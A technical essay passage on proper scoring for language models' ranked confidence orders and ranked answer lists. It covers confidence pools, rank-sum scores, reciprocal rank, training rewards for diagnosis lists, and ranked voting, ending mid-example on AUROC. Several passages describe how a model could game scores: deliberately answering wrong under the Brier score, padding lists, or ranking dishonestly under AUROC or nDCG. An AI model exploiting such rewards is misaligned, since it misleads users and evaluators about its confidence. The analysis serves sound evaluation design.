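The safest course is to check a fresh sample of answers. If the order still seems sound and only the overall difficulty has changed, one can multiply all the odds by a single factor, chosen so that the average probability matches the new accuracy. This takes far fewer checked answers than refitting the whole curve, but 50 may still be too few. If a model is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on 50 answers typically varies by about 6.5 percentage points from sample to sample, so a fall to 60% could easily be mistaken for chance variation. With 200 answers, the variation is about 3.2 points,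 and a 10-point fall would stand out.

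## Scoring an order across questions: the confidence pool

The confidence pool comes from a game that American football fans play. Contestants predict the winner of every game in a week and put a different number of points on each prediction. PoolGenius' *Confidence Points, Spread Pools, Game Winners* describes a week with 14 games, in which the points run from 1 to 14. The five most confident predictions carry 60 of the 105 points, so a contestant's result depends heavily on them.

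A language model can play the same game with its answers to any set of questions. Its order settles the points: with n answers, the top one gets n points, the next n − 1, and the last gets 1. If wᵢ is the number of points on answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

The model that ranked its answers Canberra, Suez Canal, Erie Canal, Niger would get 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 8 points, because only its Erie Canal date was wrong.

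### Why the honest order scores highest

Let pᵢ be the probability that answer i is right. The expected score is then

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Suppose that somewhere in the list an answer with probability a sits directly above an answer with a higher probability b. The upper answer carries w points and the lower one carries v, which is less than w. Together they add wa + vb to the expected score. If they swap places they add wb + va, which is larger by

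(w − v)(b − a).

Both factors are positive, so the swap always raises the expected score. Any list that is not in order of probability contains at least one such pair of neighbours, and swapping these pairs one at a time eventually produces the honest order. The honest order therefore has the highest expected score, and only answers with equal probabilities can trade places without lowering it. This is a case of the rearrangement inequality.

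If three answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, the honest order has an expected score of 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.55 = 4.45. The table compares it with the other five orders.

| Points on the 0.9 answer | Points on the 0.6 answer | Points on the 0.55 answer | Expected score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.05 | 0.40 |
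| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.70 |

The proof doesn't require the answers to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Suppose the 0.6 and 0.55 answers carry 2 points and 1 point. If they are independent, both are right 33% of the time. If both depend on a fact the model is unsure of, so that the 0.55 answer is right only when the 0.6 answer is, both are right 55% of the time. The pair's expected score is 1.75 in both cases. Dependence changes how much the score varies from one round to the next, but not its average.

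The proof assumes that the contestant wants the highest expected score. But someone who wins money only by finishing first can gain a significant advantage in large pools by picking upsets, according to *Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools*.

### What a misplaced answer costs

When two neighbouring answers are in the wrong order, the loss is the gap between their probabilities times the gap between their points. The loss is 0.30 for swapping the 0.9 and 0.6 answers, but only 0.05 for swapping the 0.6 and 0.55 answers. The pool therefore gives only a weak incentive to order near-ties correctly.

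An average loss of 0.05 points per round is hard to tell from bad luck. Swapping the 0.6 and 0.55 answers changes the score only when exactly one of them is right. If they are independent, the honest order scores one point more in 27% of rounds and one point less in 22%. The average difference takes about 780 rounds to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for telling an effect from chance. For the swap of the 0.9 and 0.6 answers, about 15 rounds are enough. A model trained with pool points as its reward will likewise learn to separate 0.9 from 0.6 long before it learns to separate 0.6 from 0.55.

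This does little harm to many users, because their own loss shrinks in the same way. If a reviewer has time to check only one of the three answers and checks the 0.6 answer instead of the 0.55 one, they catch 0.05 fewer errors on average.

A designer who cares more about one part of the list can space the points unevenly. With 12, 11 and 1 points, swapping the lower two answers lowers the score by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 0.30 for swapping the upper two. The proof still holds because it requires only that higher places carry more points. But the wider gap increases the random variation in scores as much as the loss, so it would still take about 780 rounds to detect the lower swap by comparing scores.

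A model may also report a tie. If tied answers share their points equally, tying the 0.6 and 0.55 answers gives each of them 1.5 points and brings the total expected score to 4.425, halfway between the scores for the right order and the wrong one. So a model that would give two answers the same confidence of 0.9 when asked for numbers has a small incentive to rank one above the other if it has any reason to think that one is more likely to be correct.

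### Why it pays to give the likeliest answer

When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can improve its score by deliberately answering wrong, but in a confidence pool this loses points. If the model deliberately gets wrong the answer that had a 0.55 chance of being right, and ranks it last, its expected score falls from 4.45 to 3.90.

The same holds for smaller departures. Suppose that for the lowest-ranked question the model can choose between answers with 0.55 and 0.45 chances of being right. Giving the less likely answer lowers the expected score by 0.10 if the question carries 1 point, and by 0.30 if it carries 3. For any fixed assignment of points, a more probable answer raises the expected score, and sorting the answers afterwards can raise it further but never lower it. The best strategy is therefore to give the most likely answer to every question and then rank the answers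 honestly. The last place must carry some points, because otherwise the model would lose nothing by answering that question badly.

However, a pool rewards accuracy more at the top of the order than at the bottom. With 14 answers, raising the probability of being right by 0.05 adds 0.70 points to the expected score for the top answer but only 0.05 for the bottom one. A designer can reduce this imbalance by adding a constant to every place. With 13, 12 and 11 points instead of 3, 2 and 1, the two swaps still lose 0.30 and 0.05 points, but spoiling the last answer loses 6.05 instead of 0.55. The designer can therefore raise the reward for right answers without changing the reward for good ordering, which depends only on the gaps between the points.

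### Rank-sum scores

Byrne (2016), in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, gives a more general version of this result. Each item in a ranking, which may contain ties, gets a number ρ, equal to the number of items below it minus the number above it. In a list of three without ties, the values are 2, 0 and −2. A rank-sum score has the form

g + σ₁ρ₁ + σ₂ρ₂ + … + σₙρₙ,

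where g and the σs may depend on which answers turn out right, but not on the ranking.

Lemma 4 in the paper extends the rearrangement inequality to rankings with ties. For any fixed numbers v₁ to vₙ, the sum of the products vᵢρᵢ is highest if and only if the ranking orders the items by vᵢ. Items with equal values may be ranked in either order or tied.

Theorem 5 follows by taking expected values. A rank-sum score is strictly proper if and only if, for every belief the forecaster might hold, a more probable answer has a higher expected σ. "Strictly proper" here means that only rankings that agree with the probabilities get the highest expected score, however they order equally probable answers.

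The pool passes this test. When points run from n down to 1, an answer's points equal (n + 1)/2 + ρ/2, so its σ is ½ if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected value of σ is therefore p/2, so it ranks the answers in the same order as p does.

Byrne applies the theorem to the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney count, a statistic long used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. For a confidence order, dividing this count by the number of right-wrong pairs gives the AUROC. The count is strictly proper, but AUROC is not proper in general because the number of pairs depends on the outcomes.

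A short calculation connects the count with the pool. A right answer earns one point for itself and one for every answer below it. The wrong answers below right ones add up to the count. The right answers below other right ones add up to a total that depends only on how many right answers there are. If there are r of them,

pool score = count + r(r + 1)/2.

In the example with Canberra at the top, three answers are right and two of them rank above the wrong one, so the score is 2 + 6 = 8, as before. Once the answers are fixed, r(r + 1)/2 is fixed too, so the pool and the count reward the same orders. They differ when the model can still choose its answers. A model that gets everything right has no right-wrong pairs, so its count is 0, and it could raise the count by deliberately getting one answer wrong and ranking it last. The r(r + 1)/2 points in the pool remove this incentive.

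Nobody should mark the answers until the whole order has been submitted. Byrne considers a forecaster who ranks items one at a time and learns each result before placing the next. The forecaster can put every new item above all the items that turned out wrong and below all those that turned out right. Whatever the new result is, every right item still ranks above every wrong one, so the forecaster gets a perfect score without knowing anything about the new items.

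### Paying for each comparison

A designer can replace the ranking with pairwise choices by showing the model every pair of its answers, asking which is more likely to be right, and awarding a point if the chosen answer is right. The model's best strategy is to choose the more probable answer. If its choices fit a single order, the top answer is chosen n − 1 times, the next n − 2 times, and the last never. A right answer earns a point each time it is chosen, so the scoring matches a pool with evenly spaced points, from n − 1 down to 0. Adding a point for every right answer gives the usual n to 1.

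For the three answers above, honest choices have an expected payment of 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.40. The model could also choose in a circle, preferring the 0.9 answer to the 0.6 one, the 0.6 to the 0.55, and the 0.55 to the 0.9. Each answer then wins once, and the expected payment falls to 2.05. The loss of 0.35 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.55, the one pair where the model chose the less probable answer. Honest choices can't form a circle because they follow the order of the probabilities.

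Paying for one comparison is enough if nobody knows in advance which one will count. In *Coarse Preference Elicitation*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2019) studied ways to learn part of a person's preferences. They proved that, in Savage's framework, if any scheme can make the honest report strictly best, the experimenter can also do so by offering a list of choices and paying out one at random.

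Here the designer would collect the order, draw one pair at random, and give a fixed prize if the higher-ranked answer of the pair is right. With three answers, the honest order wins the prize with probability 2.40/3 = 0.80. Swapping the top two lowers this to 0.70. Someone has to check only one answer, however long the list is. As with reference lotteries, attitudes to risk don't matter. But a single payment depends much more on luck than a full pool score does, so training on it would take many more rounds.

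### Penalties for wrong comparisons

Philosophers have arrived at nearly the same score by asking how far a set of comparisons is from the truth. *Towards an Epistemic Foundation for Comparative Confidence* (Fitelson and McCarthy, 2014) takes an existing argument that numerical degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and extends it to comparisons. *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory* (Raidl and Spohn, 2020) sets out the penalties.

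Ranking a truth above a falsehood carries no penalty, and neither does ranking two truths or two falsehoods equally. Ranking a truth and a falsehood equally carries a penalty of 1. Two penalties remain to be set: x for ranking one claim above another when both are true or both are false, and y for ranking a falsehood above a truth. Fitelson and McCarthy require x and y to be set so that someone who compares claims by their probabilities never expects a lower penalty from a different comparison.

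This requirement determines both numbers. Suppose two claims are equally probable, so that each is the only true one with probability a, and they are both true or both false with probability s. A tie then has an expected penalty of 2a, and ranking either claim above the other has an expected penalty of ya + xs. The tie must be at least as good when the claims are equally probable, but as soon as one becomes slightly more probable, ranking it higher must be at least as good as a tie. Both conditions can hold only if 2a = ya + xs for every possible a and s, which gives y = 2 and x = 0.

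The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney count gives 1 for a right comparison, ½ for a tie and 0 for a wrong one. The penalties of 0, 1 and 2 are twice the credit lost in that count. In the running example, the only mistake is ranking the wrong Erie Canal date above Niger, so the penalty is 2 and the count is 2 out of a possible 3.

Fitelson and McCarthy apply the penalties to every claim that can be formed from a set of possibilities, including combinations such as "1825 or 1821". They prove that if an order fits a set of probabilities that gives every possibility a probability above 0, no other order can do at least as well in every possible case and better in some.

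Raidl and Spohn object that the requirement behind the penalties already favours probability. They propose a measure that also rewards right comparisons, and show that it favours ranking theory, a rival account that measures strength of belief in whole numbers and combines beliefs by different rules. They conclude that accuracy alone can't determine which account of belief is rational. Their objection seems fair about rational belief, but it matters little for scoring a model, because the user wants an order of probabilities anyway.

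### Which reports a payment can make honest

A designer might ask for many things besides a ranking. Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, asked which kinds of report a payment can make honest. In their set-up, a respondent picks one of several answers to a question about an uncertain event, and the payment depends only on that choice and what happens.

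The expected payment for each report is the average of its possible payments, weighted by the respondent's probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. The respondent picks the report with the highest expected payment. These choices divide all possible beliefs into regions, one for each report. Lambert and Shoham found that suitable payments exist if and only if the regions the designer wants form a power diagram.

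A power diagram gives each report a point, called a site, and a weight. A belief belongs to the site for which its squared distance from the site, minus the site's weight, is smallest. If all the weights are equal, every belief belongs to the nearest site.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give a short proof. Write t for the belief, s for a site and w for its weight. The squared distance minus the weight is

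|s|² − 2s·t + |t|² − w,

where s·t is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term |t|² is the same for every site, so the smallest total belongs to the site with the highest value of 2s·t + w − |s|². That expression is linear in t, so it can serve as the expected payment. The argument also runs backwards, from any payment scheme to a set of sites and weights.

An order of probabilities meets the condition, and the points in a pool can serve as the sites. With three answers, the sites are (3, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2) and the other four arrangements, all with the same weight. The belief (0.9, 0.6, 0.55) has a squared distance of about 6.57 from (3, 2, 1), 6.67 from (3, 1, 2) and 7.17 from (2, 3, 1). The honest order is the nearest. The other two are further away by 0.10 and 0.60, exactly twice the expected points those swaps lose.

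The regions of a power diagram are always convex, which means that if the same report is best for two beliefs, it is also best for every belief between them. At the midpoint between two beliefs, each report's expected payment is the average of its expected payments at the two ends, so a report that is best at both ends is also best at the midpoint.

Convexity is not enough, however. An abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* notes that the power-diagram condition is stronger. Suppose a model must choose one of three reports about its answers A and B:

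- A is probably wrong.
- A and B are both probably right.
- A is probably right and B is probably wrong.

Each of the three reports covers a convex set of beliefs, but no payment rule makes honest reporting the best choice for all three. When A has a probability of exactly 0.5 and B is probably right, the model is on the border between "A is probably wrong" and "both are probably right", so these two reports must have equal expected payments. Expected payments are linear in the model's probabilities, so for the two to be equal all along that border, their difference can depend only on A's probability. The same reasoning applies to the difference between "A is probably wrong" and "A is probably right and B is probably wrong". The expected payments for the two reports that disagree about B therefore differ only through A's probability, and nothing rewards an honest opinion about B. Asking about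 B regardless of what the model thinks of A solves this and makes four possible reports.

The condition assumes that someone eventually learns what happened. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, study schemes for cases where nobody does. These schemes pay people according to how their reports relate to one another's. The condition for them also involves power diagrams, at least when they reward each task separately.

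### Questions that no payment can make honest

"Which event are you least sure about?" seems to ask for part of a confidence order, but no payment rule can always make the honest answer pay best if the respondent doesn't also have to predict whether the events will happen. Suppose there are two events. Someone who gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 should name the second. So should someone who gives them 0.1 and 0.6, because they are 90% sure that the first won't happen. Halfway between these beliefs, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, and the respondent should name the first. For a payment rule to work, the beliefs that call for the same answer must form a convex region, and the beliefs that call for naming the second event don't.

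Frongillo and Kash note that earlier researchers used the same test to show that no payment can elicit an honest report of variance, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9 but 0.25 when p is 0.5.

The problem goes away if the respondent also predicts whether each event will happen. The beliefs (0.9, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6) then lead to different reports, because a respondent with the first beliefs predicts that the first event will happen and a respondent with the second predicts that it won't. A pool with 2 points and 1 point gives the respondent an incentive to report both the predictions and their order honestly. The pairwise experiment by Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang avoided the problem by showing the model its own answers next to the questions. The problem remains if a prompt asks a model which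 of several questions it is least sure about before it has answered them.

The difficulty also disappears if each event can be tried twice, independently and with the same probability p. The designer could then pay whenever the two results for the named event differ. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest for the event whose probability is closest to 0.5. The method might work for coin tosses or machine failures, but not for one-time events such as the opening of the Erie Canal.

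Some natural questions about a whole list fail in the same way. One is "Is every answer on this list at least 70% likely to be right?" With two answers, the beliefs (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both call for "no", but their midpoint, (0.75, 0.75), calls for "yes". "Are answers A and B about equally likely to be right?" also fails, because "no" covers both the case where A is much more likely to be right and the case where B is.

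The question about near-ties works if "no" is split into two reports. The model can then report that A is clearly more likely, that B is clearly more likely, or that the two are too close to call. Suppose "too close to call" always scores 0. "A is clearly more likely" scores 0.9 if only A is right, −1.1 if only B is right, and −0.1 otherwise, and the report for B has the same scores with A and B exchanged. The expected score for choosing A is A's probability minus B's, minus 0.1, so the model should choose A only when A's probability is more than 0.1 above B's. A designer can use these reports to learn which parts of an order rest on small differences in the model's probabilities.

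To apply the 70% threshold, the user should ask which answers are above it. Frongillo and Kash analyse a scheme of this kind that Shah and Zhou designed for paying online workers, who may skip questions. Each right answer multiplies the payment by 1/0.7, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to 0. If the answers are independent, answering a question with probability p of being right multiplies the expected payment by p/0.7, so answering raises the expected payment only when p is above 0.7.

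Unlike the pool, this scheme can fail when answers depend on one another. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 probability of being right, and a second has a 0.65 probability but can be right only if the first is. The worker gets nothing if the first is wrong, so the decision to answer the second depends on its probability given that the first is right, which is 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72. The worker therefore gains on average by answering, even though 0.65 is below the threshold. Separate bets avoid this problem. If each claim that an answer is more than 70% likely to be right earns 0.3 points when the answer is right and loses 0.7 when it is wrong, the expected gain is p − 0.7, where p is the probability that the answer is right, regardless of the other answers.

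## Scoring several ranked answers to one question

A common score for a ranked list of answers is the reciprocal rank. The list gets 1 point if the first answer is right, 1/2 if the second is, 1/3 if the third is, and 0 if the right answer isn't on the list. A model that lists 1823, 1825 and 1821 for the opening of the Erie Canal gets 1/2, because the canal opened in 1825.

Let w₁, w₂, … be the points for each place, and p₁, p₂, … the probabilities of the answers the model puts there. If only one answer can be right, the expected score is

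w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … .

The expected score is the same kind of sum as in the confidence pool, so the same swapping argument applies. If each place earns fewer points than the one before and the last place still earns some, the model does best by listing its most likely candidates in order of probability.

Suppose a model gives three candidate dates probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. On a harder question, the probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31.

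| Under reciprocal ranks | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the honest order | 0.943 | 0.628 |
| Loss from swapping the first two | 0.420 | 0.015 |
| Loss from swapping the last two | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Neither the order of the answers nor past results distinguish the two cases. If a model's questions are split evenly between them, its first answer is right 63% of the time, which is far too low an estimate for one case and far too high for the other. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025), which studies ranked lists of medical answers, mentions this limitation.

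Top-k accuracy reveals even less. It gives 1 point if the right answer is anywhere in the first k places and 0 otherwise. The model should therefore put its k likeliest answers in those places, but it can arrange them in any order, so the list shows only which answers are in the top k. Reciprocal rank over three places equals half the top-1 score plus a sixth of the top-2 score plus a third of the top-3 score. These parts reward the model for putting its likeliest answer first, its two likeliest in the first two places, and its three likeliest in the first three.

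### How many answers to list

On an open-ended question, the model can choose how many answers to give. If there is no penalty for extra answers, adding one can raise the score but never lower it, so the model should list every answer it can think of.

Suppose instead that each entry costs c points. Adding an answer in place k pays when

wₖpₖ > c.

Lower-ranked answers are less likely to be correct and earn fewer points when they are, so once an answer's expected points don't exceed the penalty for listing it, no later answer's will. With reciprocal ranks and a penalty of 0.05 per answer, the first answer needs a probability above 0.05, the second above 0.10 and the third above 0.15. The model should therefore give one date on the first question and all three on the harder one.

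The length of the list now puts bounds on the answers' absolute probabilities. A single answer means that the runner-up has a probability of at most 0.10, while three answers mean that each has a probability of at least 0.15. An empty list means that even the best candidate has a probability of at most 0.05. The penalty serves the same purpose as a reference lottery, with the point where the list stops replacing the lottery's position in the ranking.

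A designer can set the same threshold at every place by deducting t × wₖ for any answer listed at place k, right or wrong. The expected gain from an entry is then wₖ(pₖ − t), which is positive exactly when pₖ is above t. With t = 0.1, the best list contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability above 10%, from most to least likely.

### Partial knowledge in exams

Research on exams dealt with the same incentives long before language models. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) looked for scoring systems under which students get the highest expected score if and only if they report their honest degrees of belief. Students report these as probabilities, which are more detailed than a ranking. The paper covers both multiple-choice questions and questions where students supply their own answers.

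In the second kind, described by Tan and colleagues, the student gives several answers with a confidence for each and earns a fixed bonus if the correct answer is among them. The bonus removes the incentive to fail deliberately that the Brier score creates on its own. With a bonus of 1, an answer with probability p, reported honestly, has an expected bonus of p and an expected penalty of p(1 − p), for a net score of p². Absurd answers therefore earn nothing, and the student does best by giving the most likely ones. In ranked-answer scoring, the points for each place provide the incentive to give likely answers.

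### Training models to write ranked lists

Since 2025, several groups have used scores like these as training rewards, mostly for medical diagnosis, where doctors routinely consider several possibilities. Taveekitworachai and colleagues turned multiple-choice medical questions into open-ended ones and trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with three rewards. One gave full marks if the right answer appeared anywhere in the list. The other two gave the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, but one used text matching to find that answer and the other used a language model to allow for different wordings.

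| Training reward | Lists with the right answer | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.0% | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Right answer anywhere | 56.6% | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| Reciprocal rank, text match | 61.6% | 0.45 | 17.0 |
| Reciprocal rank, model as judge | 60.9% | 0.49 | 4.5 |

All three rewards helped, but much of the gain came from including the right answer more often rather than ranking it higher. Among the lists that contained the right answer, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.71 for the reward that ignores position, 0.73 for text-matched reciprocal rank, and 0.80 for reciprocal rank with a model as judge. The comparison between the first two slightly understates how well the text-matched reward ranked answers, because its longer lists also included right answers that the model rated unlikely.

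None of these rewards penalizes longer lists. When the researchers trained four other models with the first two rewards, the lists grew to more than 700 entries on average, partly because the models repeated entries. The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − λ(L − 1), with a minimum of 0, where L is the number of answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A short calculation shows what this penalty should do to a reciprocal-rank reward. One answer has an expected reward of p₁, and two have (1 − λ)(p₁ + p₂/2). The second answer therefore pays only if

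p₂/p₁ > 2λ/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.1, the runner-up must be at least 22% as likely as the favourite to be worth listing, and at λ = 0.3 at least 86% as likely. From λ = 1/3 upwards, a single answer is always best. The trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B came close to this, averaging 4.71 answers per list without a penalty, 1.52 at λ = 0.1, 1.16 at 0.3, and between 1.01 and 1.05 at 0.5 and above.

Because this penalty multiplies the reward, the length of the list shows only how probable the candidates are relative to one another. Probabilities of 0.36 and 0.33 lead to the same decision about including a second answer as 0.036 and 0.033. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each entry would distinguish the two cases.

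The penalty also reduced accuracy. The share of lists with the right answer fell from 55% without the penalty to 36% at λ = 0.1 and 26% at λ = 0.5. Shorter lists can't fully explain the drop, because the λ = 0.5 copy nearly always listed just one answer, yet it was right 46% of the time when asked for a single answer in the ordinary way. Its list replies had shrunk to less than a tenth of their former length, so it may no longer have been reasoning before it gave a list.

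Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built the length penalty into the weights themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 959 pathology cases. If the right diagnosis is in place i of a list with n entries, the reward is

e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)).

A smaller τ makes the weights fall faster. The weights add up to 1 however long the list is, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the probabilities on the list. An average can't exceed its largest member, so a list containing only the most probable answer always has the highest expected reward, or ties for it. The researchers wanted broad lists at the start of a case, but this formula gives no reason to write them.

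The trained models wrote long lists anyway.

| Reward for the diagnosis | Right diagnosis on the first list | Mean length of the first list | Right final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if anywhere on the list | 62.4% | 9.56 | 31.4% |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 8.66 | 32.5% |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 7.25 | 31.6% |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 after test results | 64.8% | 7.39 | 38.2% |

One reason may be that the model gains little by shortening a list when it is unsure. With probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 and τ = 0.8, listing all three diagnoses instead of one lowers the expected reward by less than 0.01. The model could also earn a bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that would distinguish between its candidates, which gives it some reason to list more than one. Another possible reason is that training stopped well short of the maximum expected reward. Whatever the cause, one can't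 infer a probability threshold from the length of these lists.

In *SkinFlow*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rank diagnoses of skin conditions from photographs, with a reward based on the position of the first correct diagnosis. On 1,000 images from a public collection, its first diagnosis was right 29.2% of the time, and one of its first six was right 71.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 18.2% and 42.9%. Most of this lead came from parts of the method other than the ranking reward. Without a new image encoder and an earlier stage of training on image descriptions, the model reached 15.2% and 45.4%, compared with 10.1% and 31.0% for the model it started from. That smaller gain combines the effects of the position weights and of training on more diagnoses.

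The order was informative on average. The differences between successive top-k figures show that the first correct diagnosis was in first place for 29.2% of images, second for 16.9%, third for 9.3%, and sixth for only 3.4%.

Scoring the first correct answer gets complicated when several entries can be right. Suppose a judge accepts both "eczema" and "atopic dermatitis" for the same patients, with probability 0.5, and accepts "psoriasis" with probability 0.4. Ranking by probability puts psoriasis last, for an expected reciprocal rank of 0.5 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.63. Moving psoriasis to second place raises this to 0.70, because the second name for eczema adds nothing. A designer can avoid the problem by merging equivalent answers before scoring.

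A model may also put its best answer first without being rewarded for doing so. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply and rewarded it for the number of right ones, regardless of their order. In one test, each question had a single right answer, but the researchers had removed some of the text needed to find it. The right answer was among the three 27% of the time and first 19% of the time, so it came first in about 70% of the cases where the model gave it. Because any other order would have earned the same reward, the reward does nothing to maintain this ordering. On a medical dataset that allows several right diagnoses, the first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained to give one answer.

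Puri and colleagues also trained a version that states a confidence for each of its three answers, using a reward much like the scheme Shuford and colleagues proposed for exams. On the questions with missing text, fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so calibrated confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1, but the model tended to make them add up to 1. Readers can use such numbers to compare the candidates with one another, but not to judge whether the right answer is likely to be on the list.

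The wording of the request may improve calibration. According to *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), models were best calibrated when asked for a probability distribution over answers, less well calibrated when asked for their top few guesses, and worst when asked for a single confidence score.

### Voting with ranked answers

Voting also uses ranked lists, but it combines several of them to choose an answer when nobody knows the correct one, whereas scoring compares a single list with the correct answer.

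The usual method is to ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its replies, and take the commonest answer. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, asked for a ranking each time and combined eight rankings in three ways:

- Instant-runoff voting counts first places. If no answer has more than half, it removes the one with the fewest, passes those votes to the next answer on each list, and counts again.
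- Borda voting gives an answer as many points as there are candidates when it comes first, one fewer when it comes second, and so on down to 1.
- Reciprocal-rank voting gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and averages over the replies.

Suppose three replies rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B.

| Candidate | First places | After removing B | Borda points | Mean reciprocal rank |
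|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 17 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | – | 15 | 0.56 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 16 | 0.63 |

Ordinary voting ties A with C. The runoff chooses C, and the other two methods choose A. The same rankings can therefore produce different winners, and the votes alone don't show which is more likely to be right.

The researchers tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, as well as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Three of their datasets had multiple-choice questions on common sense, school science and algebra, and the other three had open-ended questions on facts, dates and scrambled words. Averaged over all six datasets, ranked voting beat majority voting by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points on every model except GPT-4-turbo, where the largest gain was 0.48. Current models may therefore gain little from ranked voting on questions this easy.

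Some of the gain probably came from the prompt instead of the votes. In a test with Llama-3-8B on the factual questions, the ranked methods beat majority voting even when each reply contained a single candidate. With one candidate, all three methods only count first places, so the ranking can't explain the difference. But adding candidates raised accuracy further, which suggests that the lower places carry useful information. Taking the first answer from a single ranked reply, without a vote, brought no consistent improvement.

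Rankings also broke some ties. On the common-sense questions, majority voting tied 5.1% of the time and reciprocal-rank voting 2.3%.

A large winning margin shows that the model's replies agree, not that the winning answer is probably right. If a model makes the same mistake in all eight replies, the wrong answer wins every kind of vote by the largest possible margin. Wang and colleagues measured how often the winner was right and how often votes tied, but not whether winners with wider margins were right more often. Anyone who wanted to use the margin as a measure of confidence would first have to compare it with checked answers.

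## When a ranking score stops rewarding honesty

A confidence pool rewards the honest order because the points for each place don't depend on the results. Some scores, including AUROC, lose this guarantee because they divide by a number that depends on which answers turn out right. Many contests also lose it by rewarding only the highest scorer.

### A divisor that depends on the results

AUROC divides by the number of right-wrong pairs. Byrne uses four events to show how this can let a dishonest ranking score higher than an honest one.

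Suppose a model answers four questions about a regulation without knowing which of three versions is in force. Only answers 1 and 2 are right under the first version, only answer 3 under the second, and only answer 4 under the third. In Byrne's example, these cases have probabilities of 8/16, 7/16 and 1/16. The honest order therefore ties answers 1 and 2 for first place, followed by answer 3 and then answer 4. The dishonest order moves answer 3 to the top.

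| Right answers | Probability | Right-wrong pairs | Pairs the honest order gets right | Pairs the dishonest order gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8/16 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7/16 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The expected AUROC is

honest: 8/16 × 4/4 + 7/16 × 1/3 = 31/48 ≈ 0.646

dishonest: 8/16 × 2/4 + 7/16 × 3/3 = 33/48 ≈ 0.688.

Moving answer 3 to the top gains two pairs if it is right and loses two if answers 1 and 2 are right. The loss is more likely, so the move lowers the expected pair count from 39/16 to 37/16. But each pair adds 1/3 to AUROC when one answer is right and 1/4 when two are. The move therefore raises expected AUROC, because the expected gain is 14/48 and the expected loss is 12/48.

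A ranking score can't reward a dishonest order when there are fewer than four answers. The score is divided by the number of pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer. If the answers include both kinds, two answers always give one such pair and three always give two, so the divisor doesn't vary. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that for any set of four or more answers, some form of dependence between them makes the score reward a dishonest order.

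They find the same fault in nDCG, a standard score for search results. It adds up the weights of the positions where relevant items appear, here 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third, then divides by the highest total possible for that number of relevant items. Suppose the probability is 0.45 that only item 1 is relevant, 0.54 that only items 2 and 3 are, and 0.01 that only item 2 is. The honest order, from most to least likely to be relevant, is 2, 3, 1. It has an expected nDCG of 0.775, while the order 1, 2, 3 has 0.831. Three items are enough to show the fault because the divisor changes with the number of relevant items, from 1 for one to 1.63 for two.

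Byrne's other example has 100 outcomes, 10 of which share some feature. The forecaster is unsure which of two theories is true and gives each a probability of one half.

| | The 10 outcomes with the feature | The other 90 | Right-wrong pairs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under theory A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2,500 |
| Probability under theory B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 850 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.70 | |

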